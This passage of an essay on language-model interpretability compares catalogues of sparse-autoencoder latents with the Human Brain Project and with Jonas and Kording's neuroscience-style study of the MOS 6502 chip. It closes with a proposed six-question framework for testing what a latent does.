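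A claim that most latents in a dictionary are interpretable has the same weakness. A latent can be active on a recognisable kind of text without affecting what the model writes. Laboratories should therefore report separately how many latents have a plausible label and how many change the model's behaviour when removed.

#### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project started in 2013 with EU funding. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left.

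On July 7, 2014, neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They objected to the project's narrow approach and the quality of its governance, and asked for a transparent review. Without one, they wanted the money to go to broader neuroscience, preferably through grants to individual researchers, and they threatened to boycott the project's partner programmes. More than 150 scientists signed at first, and the total later passed 750. An independent committee recommended bringing cognitive research back, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body.

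The project ended in September 2023 without a simulated brain, having received €607 million. (Scientific American attributes €406 million of this to the EU, while the official assessment attributes all of it.) It produced an atlas with three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain structures, which researchers used to identify six previously unknown regions of the prefrontal cortex. A trial with 356 patients is testing whether the project's personalised brain models can guide epilepsy surgery.

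Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) assessed the Human Brain Project very positively in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an expert report for the European Commission. They counted over 3,000 publications and about 8,500 returning users of EBRAINS, the project's online platform, and found that the project had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets. But Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the project, told Scientific American: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

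These verdicts are compatible because they rest on different standards. Pipa and colleagues took the project's specific objective to be building a digital infrastructure for neuroscience, which it did. Frégnac was looking for an understanding of the brain. We also can't learn from usage figures what the same money would have achieved as grants to individual laboratories.

The Human Brain Project had shared data, common tools and a public platform, so these can't be enough to guarantee a success like the Human Genome Project's. One important difference is that people can agree on when a genome has been sequenced, but not on when the brain has been understood. A laboratory that promises a dictionary for every layer of a model has a goal like the Human Genome Project's, while one that promises to explain the model has a goal closer to the Human Brain Project's.

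### Does a complete map bring understanding?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors in enough detail to simulate it perfectly. Jonas and Kording applied the methods to simulations of the chip starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

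The simplest method was to disable one transistor at a time and see whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and disabling one can stop a single game because only that game needs the operation. It would therefore be careless to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

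Other methods also found patterns that revealed little about how the chip works:

- A few transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording examined five of them and knew that none was directly involved in setting it.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation.
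- A statistical test of which areas influence each other correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. It missed an influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarises all the transistors with six patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. This was correct but says little about how the chip processes information.

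Jonas and Kording also argue by analogy, and they admit that brains differ from chips in many ways. But most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, it isn't random, and researchers can observe and change everything in it. If a method fails under those conditions, there is little reason to trust it on a brain. An analogy can therefore hold despite large differences if they all should have made the method more likely to work in the case where it failed.

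The argument is somewhat weaker for language models. Jonas and Kording used only three games, didn't test SAEs or transcoders, and couldn't run simple programs that isolate one operation, whereas interpretability researchers can give a model a thousand problems that involve only addition. But language models don't have designers who can explain them, as chips do, so it is harder to notice when a method has produced a misleading result like the *Donkey Kong* transistor.

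Their main recommendation, to try methods on systems that people already understand, transfers well to language models. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, which gives interpretability researchers a model whose workings they already know. A method that fails on such a model is suspect, but one that succeeds could still fail on a trained model, which is much less tidy.

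Jonas and Kording needed the map of the chip to build their simulation and run their experiments. They still lacked a way to get from the map to an explanation.

Hu and colleagues try to supply such a way in their November 2026 paper. They argue that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face the same gaps between evidence and explanation, and propose that both ask a series of questions. For a latent labelled "deception", these would be:

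1. How much does the finding depend on the method of measurement?
2. Is a single latent the right thing to study, or would a neuron, a circuit or a whole pattern of activity explain the behaviour better?
3. Does the model use the information, or is it merely present?
4. If changing the latent changes the behaviour, what operation does the latent perform?
5. How does it work together with other parts?
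6. What stays the same in other training runs, tasks or models?

The cited evidence suggests that both fields have these gaps. Researchers can tell what kind of object someone is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task.

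Removing a part of a system can make that part look more or less important than it is. When scientists suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so the silenced region looks more essential than it is. In language models, later parts can partly compensate for a missing attention head, which makes the head look less important than it is.

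An experiment on mice shows why the fifth question matters. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Evidently each half can restore the other's activity. If two latents in a model back each other up like this, a catalogue made by removing one latent at a time would list both as useless.

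Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow Hu and colleagues' proposed framework reach more reliable conclusions. But the framework has a better basis than most comparisons between models and brains, because the problems it addresses arise whenever many interacting parts can carry the same information or compensate for one another, whether those parts are cells or numbers. A catalogue could also be improved by recording which of the framework's six questions somebody has answered for each label. Automatic labels usually come only from the passages that activate a latent, so most would have no answer even to the third question.
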